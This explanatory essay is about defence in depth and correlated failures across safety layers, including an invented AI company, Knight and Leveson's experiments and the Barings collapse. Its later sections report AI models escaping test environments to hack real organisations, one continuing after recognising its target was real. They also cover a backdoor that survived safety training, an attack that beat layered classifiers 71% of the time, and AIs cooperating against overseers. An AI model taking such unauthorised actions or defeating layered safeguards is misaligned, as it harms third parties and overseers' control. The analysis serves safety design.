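# Why several safety layers can still fail: insiders, collusion, reviewers and residual risk

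## What is defence in depth, and what does it assume?

Defence in depth is a way of protecting a system with several safeguards against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm or reduce it. Each safeguard, or layer, can be a piece of equipment (a backup pump), a rule (two signatures on a payment) or a person whose job is to check. Nuclear engineers developed the approach most fully, and hospitals, computer security teams and AI developers have since adopted it. In its glossary entry *Defense-in-depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says designers should create several independent and redundant layers so that nobody has to rely on one layer alone, however robust it is.

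Defence in depth is attractive because it lets a designer get high reliability from mediocre parts. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the NRC, gives the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines. It is less likely to lose all power than a ship with a single engine, no matter how much effort goes into perfecting that one. Mixing engine types helps further, since a fault specific to diesel engines would leave a steam engine running.

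### Trenches and reactors

Defence in depth began as a military idea. A commander who expects to lose the front line prepares others behind it, so that an attacker who breaks through meets fresh resistance and loses momentum. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, a short account by its historian Thomas Wellock, starts with the trench systems of the French and German armies in the First World War. The people responsible for safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, which were part of the American wartime atomic bomb programme, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. Behind the backup shutdown system they added a "last ditch" safety device, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

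According to Drouin and colleagues, a 1957 US study of the consequences of major reactor accidents already called for multiple lines of defence. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear writing in 1958, at Hanford, according to Wellock. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The term never settled into one meaning. Drouin and colleagues reviewed some sixty years of regulatory papers and found that authors had defined it to suit the document they were writing.

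The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published one of the more careful versions. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the work of its nuclear safety advisory group, sets out five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails:

1. Conservative design and high-quality construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect failures and bring abnormal operation back within limits.
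3. Engineered safety features control the accidents that the designers foresaw.
4. Staff manage a severe accident so that it does not get worse.
5. Emergency teams outside the plant reduce the harm from any radioactive release.

Early designs had only three levels. Engineers expanded the scheme after studying severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. Prevention still comes first. The advisory group reasons that a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, so measures that keep it in that state are more effective and predictable than measures that deal with the aftermath.

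### Preventing, detecting, halting, limiting

The nuclear terms describe four jobs that a layer can do, which are easiest to see with fire. Keeping flammable material away from heat prevents a fire, a smoke alarm detects one, an extinguisher stops it, and fire zones and walls between duplicate safety systems limit what it can destroy. A single layer sometimes does two of these jobs, but one job can't replace another. Counting layers can hide a missing job, as in a building with four smoke alarms and no extinguisher.

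The same problem appears in the guarding of nuclear sites. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that fences, locks and cameras are not independent layers, because each of them only detects or delays an intruder and needs somebody to respond. If the guards do not come, an intruder will eventually get past every fence, however many there are.

Computer security adopted the idea and kept its military assumption of an enemy. Katherine Teitler, a security journalist, credits the US National Security Agency with first applying the strategy to networks. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, describes its basic premise as slowing down an attacker who has already got in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the strategy more broadly in its glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, as combining people, technology and operations to put up barriers across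 an organisation. A network's layers therefore include the staff who grant passwords and read the alerts. Unlike a cracked pipe, an intruder who is blocked at one point looks for another way through.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safety comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese stood one behind another. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and its holes are unintended weaknesses that open and close. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, but it causes harm when the holes in every slice happen to line up.

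Some holes are active failures, the slips and unsafe acts that immediately precede an accident. Others are latent and can exist for months without causing harm. If a hospital pharmacy stores two drugs in similar packaging next to each other, nothing goes wrong until someone in a hurry picks up the wrong box. Blaming that person doesn't fix the storage problem. Reason's model shifted attention from individuals to the conditions they work in, which is one reason people who work on patient safety embraced it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who had attended a conference where six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams.

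The same paper notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. This emphasis is sensible for medical mishaps. It is a limitation when somebody has both the motive and the means to line the holes up, because a model of randomly drifting holes gives no way to estimate how often a person will align them on purpose.

### Why AI developers adopted it

Researchers long treated AI safety as a search for one very dependable technique. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the "unitary model" and argue that defence in depth has displaced it because no known technique is dependable enough. They report that OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse.

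The evidence on individual techniques supports this view. Using developers' own figures, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text crafted to get around its safeguards, had become slightly less successful over time. But for models released up to July 2025, an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a "backdoor", which made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in its input. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove the behaviour. This gives reason to doubt not only any single technique but also combinations of similar ones.

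Developers now apply safeguards at several stages of a model's life. Clare and colleagues describe training that discourages harmful behaviour, then filters around the released product that catch harmful requests or answers, then monitoring of how people use it, and finally society's ability to absorb harm and recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, endorses the approach in general terms: "All systems can be made more robust by layering multiple safeguards". It compares the layers with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. This comparison favours layering, because a vaccine that fails does not make a mask less effective. The experts also expect layering to help less against systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, than against accidents, malfunctions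 and malicious use.

### An invented example

Much of this work concerns outsiders who misuse a model, but a company's own staff can also change what its model does. The following invented example is about staff.

An AI company runs an assistant that the public uses. Before every conversation, the model receives a standing set of instructions, which the company can change at any time without retraining the model. One instruction is to refuse help with making weapons. Someone on the product team drafts a change that is supposed to make the assistant more useful to chemistry teachers but also weakens this instruction. The author may have overlooked this or intended it, and the text would look the same either way. The company has five safety layers that could stop the change from causing harm.

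| Layer | What it does | Kind | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permission | Lets only listed staff edit the instructions | Prevents | Platform administrator |
| Peer review | Requires a second person to approve or reject the change | Prevents | Reviewer |
| Automated check | Tries the new instructions on a fixed set of test requests and blocks the release if the model answers badly | Prevents | Platform administrator |
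| Monitoring after release | Samples live conversations and raises an alarm | Detects | Monitoring lead |
| Authority to halt | Restores the old instructions or takes the assistant offline | Halts | Head of operations |

The chief executive runs none of the layers, but everyone in the table ultimately reports to the chief executive and can be given orders by them. The platform administrator appears twice, as often happens with such jobs, because the same software holds the permissions and runs the check.

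The company has five layers, but they give it only three chances to stop the chemistry change. Access permission doesn't stop the change, because its author is a permitted editor. Review and the automated check can each stop it on their own. Monitoring and the authority to halt work only together, because an alarm doesn't stop the bad instructions unless someone acts on it, and the head of operations has little reason to intervene without an alarm. This third chance comes only after the public has been using the altered assistant for some time.

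Nothing in the table limits the harm in the meantime, though a quick halt shortens it. The company sends each change to all its users at once, but it could start with a small group. This is a form of staged release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an option for developers. The risk that remains after all the layers are in place is called residual risk, and a careful designer records it.

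### What the layers take for granted

The company's confidence in its five layers depends on three assumptions.

**Layers fail independently.** This assumption means that the failure of one layer does not change the chance that another fails. The IAEA's advisory group treats independence as a key element of defence in depth, and most of the calculated benefit of adding layers depends on it. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Nuclear engineers know that full independence is sometimes impossible. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the systems meant to deal with it. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the vessel that holds the reactor core, independent levels may not be feasible, so designers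 rely instead on better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins. In the invented company, the reviewer and the person who wrote the automated tests might have learned what a dangerous instruction looks like from the same guide, so both could miss the same one.

Defence in depth also assumes that nobody can switch off many layers, though accounts of it state this assumption less often. The IAEA's group names equipment failures, human errors inside the plant and events that begin outside it as the dangers. The holes in Reason's model move by chance. Computer security does consider a deliberate opponent, but Teitler's attacker starts outside the system and has to work inwards. An operator, meaning a person inside the organisation with authority to run or change the system or its safeguards, is already past several barriers and may have the access needed to get through others.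 The platform administrator can edit both the permission list and the automated check in one afternoon, without breaking into anything.

**Defence in depth assumes that each layer works in practice as it does on paper.** This assumption fails if, for example, a procedure requires review of every change but the reviewer approves forty a day without reading them. The IAEA's group addresses one version of this problem by ruling that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing. It also makes quality assurance and safety culture prerequisites for all five levels, since a level doesn't protect anyone if staff neglect it. An inattentive reviewer, or a test set that no longer resembles what users ask, is harder to notice than a missing pump because the layer still appears to be in place. Clare and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on how well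 AI safeguards perform in real use, partly because developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

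## How much protection is left when layers can fail together?

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. If layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Suppose two such layers each miss one harmful change in ten. The second catches nine-tenths of what the first let through, so one harmful change in a hundred gets past both. Under this product rule, n layers with miss rates m₁, m₂, …, mₙ have a combined miss rate of m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

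Dung and Mai compare ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten with a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. If the ten fail independently, they will almost never all fail at once, so together they are much safer than the single technique. But if they always fail together, all ten will fail one time in ten, and a company would be better off with the single technique.

The chance that two layers both miss is always the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses *given that the first has missed*. The product rule is the special case where the layers are independent, so that condition makes no difference. When it does make a difference, the designer needs to know how a reviewer performs on the changes that got past the earlier layers, and the reviewer's general record may be a poor guide to that.

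### One blind spot, five layers

Real layers mostly fall between Dung and Mai's two extremes. For example, the invented AI company has five layers protecting its public assistant's standing instructions. Suppose that each layer misses 10% of harmful changes and, to keep the sums simple, that each could stop a change by itself. The people who run the layers all learned to recognize dangerous instructions from the same internal guide, which leaves out one family of chemistry. Changes involving that family make up 1% of harmful changes, and every layer misses them.

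Out of 100,000 harmful changes, then, 1,000 fall into the gap in the guide and pass every layer. Each layer misses 10,000 in total, so it misses 9,000 of the other 99,000, or one in eleven. If the layers fail independently on those 99,000, the product rule applies to them.

| Number of layers | Changes that get past every layer if the layers are independent | Changes that get past every layer if 1,000 fall into a shared gap |
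|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,818 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,074 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,007 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,001 |

With five layers, the combined miss rate is about 1%, a thousand times the 0.001% that the product rule gives. Of the 1,001 changes missed in every 100,000, nearly all are ones that the guide left out. Adding a sixth layer run by someone with the same guide would stop fewer than one more change in 100,000, and even fifty such layers together would stop fewer than one more.

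The five layers give the company only three chances to stop a bad change. Under the product rule, counting three chances instead of five raises the number of bad changes that get through from 1 to 100. With the shared gap in the guide, the number rises only from 1,001 to 1,074, because the gap accounts for most of the changes that get through in either case.

The company could easily fail to notice the gap. If it tests the layers one at a time, it will find that each misses 10% of harmful changes, whether or not there is a gap. To detect the gap, it has to put the same harmful changes through all five layers and count how many get past all of them. Even then, it will miss the gap if the testers write the changes from the guide, because none of those changes will fall into the gap.

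Sample size is another obstacle. If a test of n harmful changes produces no joint misses, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test of 300 harmful changes with no joint misses therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%. To support a claim of 0.001%, the company would need to test about 300,000 harmful changes without a joint miss.

### The beta-factor model

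Engineers call the failure of several layers for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed in 1975. It divides the failures of a component into those that affect it alone and those that affect all its duplicates at once. Beta (β) is the fraction that affect them all. If one component fails with probability Q when somebody needs it, the probability that all n copies fail is approximately

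βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the invented company, Q is 0.1. Beta is also 0.1, because one in ten of each layer's misses comes from the gap in the guide. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.09⁵, or 1.0006%.

The number of layers, n, appears only in the second term, so adding layers shrinks that term towards zero but leaves βQ unchanged. Copies of a component can therefore never be more than 1/β times as reliable as a single one. The best possible improvement is tenfold when β is 10% and a hundredfold when it is 1%.

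In industrial safety, engineers estimate beta by scoring a design. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has a checklist that includes questions about physical separation, differences in technology and the training of maintenance staff. The score gives a beta between 1% and 10% for a set of sensors. The invented company's figure is at the high end of the range engineers assume for hardware.

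The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every copy, whereas a real one, such as a bad batch of valves, may disable two out of four. Later models add parameters for these partial failures. The AI company has a more serious problem, which is a lack of data. The nuclear industry can estimate such parameters from pooled records of equipment failures, but a company with a two-year-old review process has nothing comparable, so its beta would be a guess. Beta may also grow, for instance when a run of tight deadlines leads everyone to loosen their checks at once.

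### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Researchers can test whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and choosing the output by majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

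Each version first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases. Six programs made no errors, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 130 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with very high statistical confidence. Shared failures occurred among programs from different universities as well as among those from the same university.

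The experiment used one small numerical problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other settings. Knight and Leveson warned against generalising too far. The experiment is still hard to dismiss as an argument against *assuming* independence, because the conditions were about as favourable to independence as they could be. The students worked apart, and no manager or shared code connected them.

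Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how this can happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of θ's average plus its variance. The product rule leaves out the variance, so it underestimates the chance of joint failure unless every input is equally hard.

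The effect is large at the invented company. Suppose there is no faulty guide, but 90% of harmful changes are fairly obvious (each layer misses 5% of them) and 10% are subtle (each layer misses 55%). The average miss rate is still 10%. Even if the five layers never influence each other, about 0.5% of harmful changes will get past all of them, which is five hundred times what the product rule gives. Adding layers still lowers the combined miss rate, because each one catches almost half of the subtle changes that reach it, but the rate falls more slowly than the product rule implies. A blind spot would instead set a minimum that extra layers could not reduce.

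### Language models that make the same mistakes

The company might use one language model to grade the assistant's answers in its automated check and another to monitor live conversations. Two studies from 2025 suggest that models from different developers are more alike than they seem, so buying from two developers may not make the two layers as independent as it appears to.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly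 correlated errors even when they differed in both.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined how similarity between models affects oversight. Two models that are each 95% accurate will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Across more than a hundred models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' capability.

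Neither study gives a value of beta for a safety system. The 60% figure is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. A safety check usually outputs only "harmful" or "harmless", so two checks that fail on the same case give the same wrong answer. The protection from layers depends on how often they fail on the same cases, which varies by task. Developers have also since replaced most of the models in both studies. The direction of the trend is more useful than the figure itself. If better models make more similar mistakes, a company that upgrades both its automated check and its monitoring could lower each miss rate but raise the share of misses that the two have in common. A human reviewer adds a different kind of judgement, although people and classifiers can also miss the same cases.

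### Do alignment techniques fail for the same reasons?

The methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place may overlap in a similar way. Dung and Mai examined which of seven general conditions could make each of seven such methods fail.

Three of the methods train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the judgements. In the AI-feedback version (RLAIF), another model supplies them, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as honesty, and adjusts them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person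 breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a new model learns from the combined result.

The seven conditions need some explanation too:

- **Cost:** the method is so expensive, or weakens the product so much, that developers skip it.
- **Leap:** AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to share human goals early in training.
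- **AIs cooperate:** AI systems that should check each other work together against the people in charge.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard to judge:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

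In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the method.

| Method | Cost | Leap | Early deception | AIs cooperate | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
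| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three feedback methods fail under nearly the same conditions. Five conditions defeat all three, and the only difference is that RLHF does not depend on one AI system to judge another. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared approach, since all three methods adjust an already trained model and assume that judging work is easier than doing it. These methods are also cheap. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared problems, but they cost so much that a company racing its competitors is unlikely to adopt them.

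Debate and representation engineering complement each other. Debate can expose an early deceiver that representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not rely on a human judge who can follow the argument or on two debaters who refuse to cooperate with each other. Dung and Mai conclude that the pair would prevent almost all of the seven failures. Their table lists bad generalisation as a weakness of both methods, although they write in their discussion as if representation engineering avoided it. They also know of no leading general-purpose model with debate built in, so it is still unclear whether the two methods can work together.

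They rightly call the analysis exploratory. It covers only a sample of methods and an incomplete list of conditions. The entries are judgements about how methods would behave in circumstances that have mostly not arisen, and a few are doubtful even by the paper's own account. For example, the text suggests that iterated amplification may be open to both deception and cooperation between AI systems, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither.

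A "yes" in the table also doesn't show how often a method would fail. Two methods that deception could defeat might fail on different models, so the table doesn't give a value for beta. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, testing and company controls, which are the layers most likely to differ from training methods. The table does support the narrower conclusion that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training should not count as three independent layers.

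### An opponent who looks for the gap

So far the harmful changes have arrived at random, and 1% of them fell into the gap. That percentage depends on the changes as well as the layers. Someone who knows where the gap is will send every change through it, so the combined miss rate for that person's changes is 100%, even though the layers are the same. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the average difficulty of the inputs matters for accidents because they occur across the whole range, but an opponent can pick the input on which the defences are worst.

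An opponent who doesn't know where the gap is still has a 63% chance of hitting it in 100 unrelated attempts if it covers 1% of cases. Against five independent layers with the same individual miss rates, the chance that any of those 100 attempts succeeds would be about one in a thousand. Real opponents also learn from each failure, and once they find the gap they can reuse it until somebody closes it.

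Ian McKenzie, Oskar Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a layered AI safeguard in which one classifier screened requests to a model and another screened its answers. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, existing attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed for the layered structure succeeded 71% of the time. Testing with only the existing attacks would therefore have greatly underestimated the system's miss rate.

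For this reason, a record of accidents is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, and a beta that engineers estimate from broken pumps doesn't apply to people. Layers can still work against an opponent by making it harder to find a way through. If a blocked attempt alerts somebody or leads to the person losing access, they may not get 100 attempts. The search is also harder if they can't tell which layer stopped them. An employee of the invented company may not need to search at all, because they have read the same guide as everyone else.

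### Did several AI companies share one weak tester?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece by Advania UK's technology chief, attributed three of four such incidents to one outside evaluator, Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* linked every incident disclosed by then to Irregular's test environment. If so, competing companies with separate safety programmes shared a weak point.

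Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks in which a model might have to break into a made-up company and retrieve hidden information.

The companies' accounts support the narrower claim. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, all of which began in or around Irregular's environment. In a statement of 4 August on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where one attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The next day, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

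In September Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One of the three again had the same name as a fictional target. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

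All four companies had an incentive to blame a contractor, and the Meta and Google accounts come through reporters. But Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally left internet access open, and it traces its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue.

The most serious incident, the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so the claim that every incident involved Irregular is wrong. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that the test environment had no direct internet connection, and that the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched packages for them.

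The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) confirms that its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have. Unnoticed internet access, a broken access control and access granted on purpose are different failures, and a better contractor would have fixed only the first. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, reports that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October. Irregular accounts for a cluster of them.

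Within the cluster, Irregular and its customers describe the shared cause differently. Irregular describes a single test scenario and focuses on the fictional company whose name turned out to belong to a real website. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one of the other two, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the other, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company. An open internet connection can explain both of these incidents, whereas the choice of name cannot. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular has not published a total number of incidents.

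The shared contractor made several companies fail together. The failure inside each company is more interesting for defence in depth, because a single false belief weakened several layers. Anthropic thought that the test environment was sealed, so it told its models that they had no internet access. This made the models less cautious, because they mistook real computers for part of the test. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses on released products, to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

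Most of the protection therefore depended on containment, which neither company checked well enough. Anthropic says validating the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the tests live or reading the logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

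One layer, the model's own judgement, did not fail completely. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached the same conclusion in four runs and carried on in all of them. Three incidents are too few to show how much protection a model's judgement adds, and Anthropic is cautious about comparing the two models.

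Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. That rarity fits the earlier arithmetic, and a test of a few hundred runs would probably have found no incidents. Irregular also says the logs were hard to monitor because the models were supposed to be hacking.

### What partly correlated layers are worth

A combined miss rate of 1% is still ten times better than 10%, so the invented company would be foolish to remove four of its layers just because they share a blind spot. How much the extra layers help depends on how many of each layer's misses the others share. The figures below again assume that each layer misses 10% of harmful changes.

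| Share of each layer's misses that all layers have in common | Combined miss rate with two layers | Combined miss rate with five layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even when the layers share half of their misses, a second layer nearly halves the harm. With moderate overlap, the second layer provides most of the reduction in harm that extra layers can achieve, and later ones add little. The table assumes that adding a layer doesn't weaken the others, which the political scientist Scott Sagan has disputed.

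In a second 1986 paper, *An Empirical Study of Failure Probabilities in Multi-Version Software*, Knight and Leveson grouped their 27 programs into threes and let each group vote. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a group of three on about 37. Voting thus made the programs about 19 times more reliable. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Voting was still worthwhile, but assuming independence would have overstated its benefit by a factor of more than 30.

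The invented company can use the same calculation to choose a sixth layer. One candidate is a meticulous reviewer who misses only 1% of harmful changes in general but trained on the same guide, and so misses everything in the gap. The other is an outside chemist who has never seen the guide and misses half of all harmful changes, including half of those in the gap. Adding the meticulous reviewer leaves the combined miss rate at 1%, while adding the chemist lowers it to 0.5%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with a higher failure rate if it fails in different ways from the techniques already in use.

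## What can someone do who controls several layers?

The outside chemist helps only if every change has to reach her. If the platform administrator can publish new instructions without sending them to her, her different training doesn't help. A person with that kind of access is a shared cause of failure, like the faulty guide, because one mistake or bad decision by that person can disable several layers at once.

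Designers therefore need to consider who can change each layer when they count layers. Five layers protect much better against a careless or dishonest insider when a different person controls each one than when one person can switch them all off, but tests of miss rates won't reveal this difference.

### Layers against people

Officially, the platform administrator runs only two of the invented company's five layers, but the administrator also maintains the software that the reviewer and the monitoring lead use. The administrator can therefore merge a change (add it to the live instructions) without a review and silence the monitoring alarms. The company may never have decided to grant these powers. Perhaps an administrator once needed them to fix a fault on a Sunday night and kept them.

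The table shows who can switch off each layer or get a change past it.

| Layer | Reviewer | Platform administrator | Monitoring lead | Head of operations | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access permission | no | yes | no | no | by order |
| Peer review | yes | yes | no | no | by order |
| Automated check | no | yes | no | no | by order |
| Monitoring after release | no | yes | yes | no | by order |
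| Authority to halt | no | no | no | yes | by order |

The smallest disabling group is the smallest set of people who could together switch off or pass every layer. Only the administrator can alter the automated check, and only the head of operations can halt a release, so the group must include both. Those two people can switch off or pass all five layers, so the group needs no one else. If the chief executive can direct both of them, the smallest disabling group is the chief executive alone.

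Even a count of two is slightly too high. With the alarms silenced, an administrator acting alone could release a harmful change and keep it running until the head of operations heard about it some other way, such as from a user's complaint.

The number of such groups also matters. If three people share the administrator's job and each has full powers, the smallest disabling group still has two members, but three different pairs could do the damage. Both figures measure opportunity, not how likely anyone is to try. A company can work out opportunity from its own records, but it can only guess at its employees' intentions.

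### Finding the group in any design

The same method works for any set of safeguards:

1. List the layers, and note which ones need another layer in order to work, as the authority to halt needs an alarm.
2. Beside each layer, write down everyone who can switch it off, let a case through it or control the information it relies on. Use the permissions that the software actually grants, and include deputies, contractors and anyone who can give themselves access.
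3. Where a layer takes two people to change, write the pair as a single entry.
4. Look for one person who can disable every layer. If there is none, try every pair, then every group of three, and stop at the first group that succeeds.
5. Do the search again with managers included, on the assumption that their staff obey them.

Starting with any layer that only one person can disable saves time, because that person must belong to every group that can disable all the layers. Larger organisations can use a short program for the search, since 20 people form only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Reliability engineers do something similar with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine. They look for the smallest set of failures that would bring down the whole system, called a minimal cut set.

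The answer goes out of date whenever somebody changes jobs or gains a permission, so a company has to repeat the search. The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to list those who operate a layer and forget those who supply its information. The collapse of a British bank shows how much a company can miss when it leaves out the second group.

### The trader who kept his own records

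Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after huge losses at a subsidiary in Singapore. The findings of the official inquiry were published that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented them to the House of Commons the same day, and his statement is in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament.

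Nick Leeson joined Barings' Singapore subsidiary in 1992 as its general manager and head trader. He also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. He was betting on the direction of Japanese markets without permission, while his managers believed he was making low-risk profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the inquiry, his control of both offices let him make unauthorised trades and then alter the record of them. His hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They were £827 million on 27 February 1995, and closing his positions cost another £100 million.

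Barings had many other layers. Managers in London supplied the money that the Singapore office asked for, and the bank had a credit committee, internal auditors and outside auditors. Regulators in several countries supervised parts of the group. Leeson had no authority over any of these layers, but many of them relied on figures from his office, so he weakened them by controlling the records. The group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million but left out £185 million that Leeson had lost that year.

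Leeson's control of the back office explains only part of the failure. Managers in London had enough information to be suspicious. They appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and they did not ask why. Nobody checked Singapore's requests for money against known trades. Leeson reported through more than one line of management, and Clarke told the Commons that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for him throughout 1994. The inquiry mainly blamed individuals for not doing their jobs properly. Separating trading from the back office in Singapore would have made the losses much harder to hide, but attentive managers could have found them even without that separation.

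One layer, internal audit, partly worked. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but they couldn't enforce this, and Barings did not carry it out. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of that year, when they were still smaller than its capital of about £350 million.

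Leeson probably disabled the safety layers on his own. The inquiry could not establish whether he had acted alone, because legal obstacles kept it from seeing some of the documents in Singapore. He declined to cooperate with the inquiry, and his solicitors called the conclusions in its report inaccurate.

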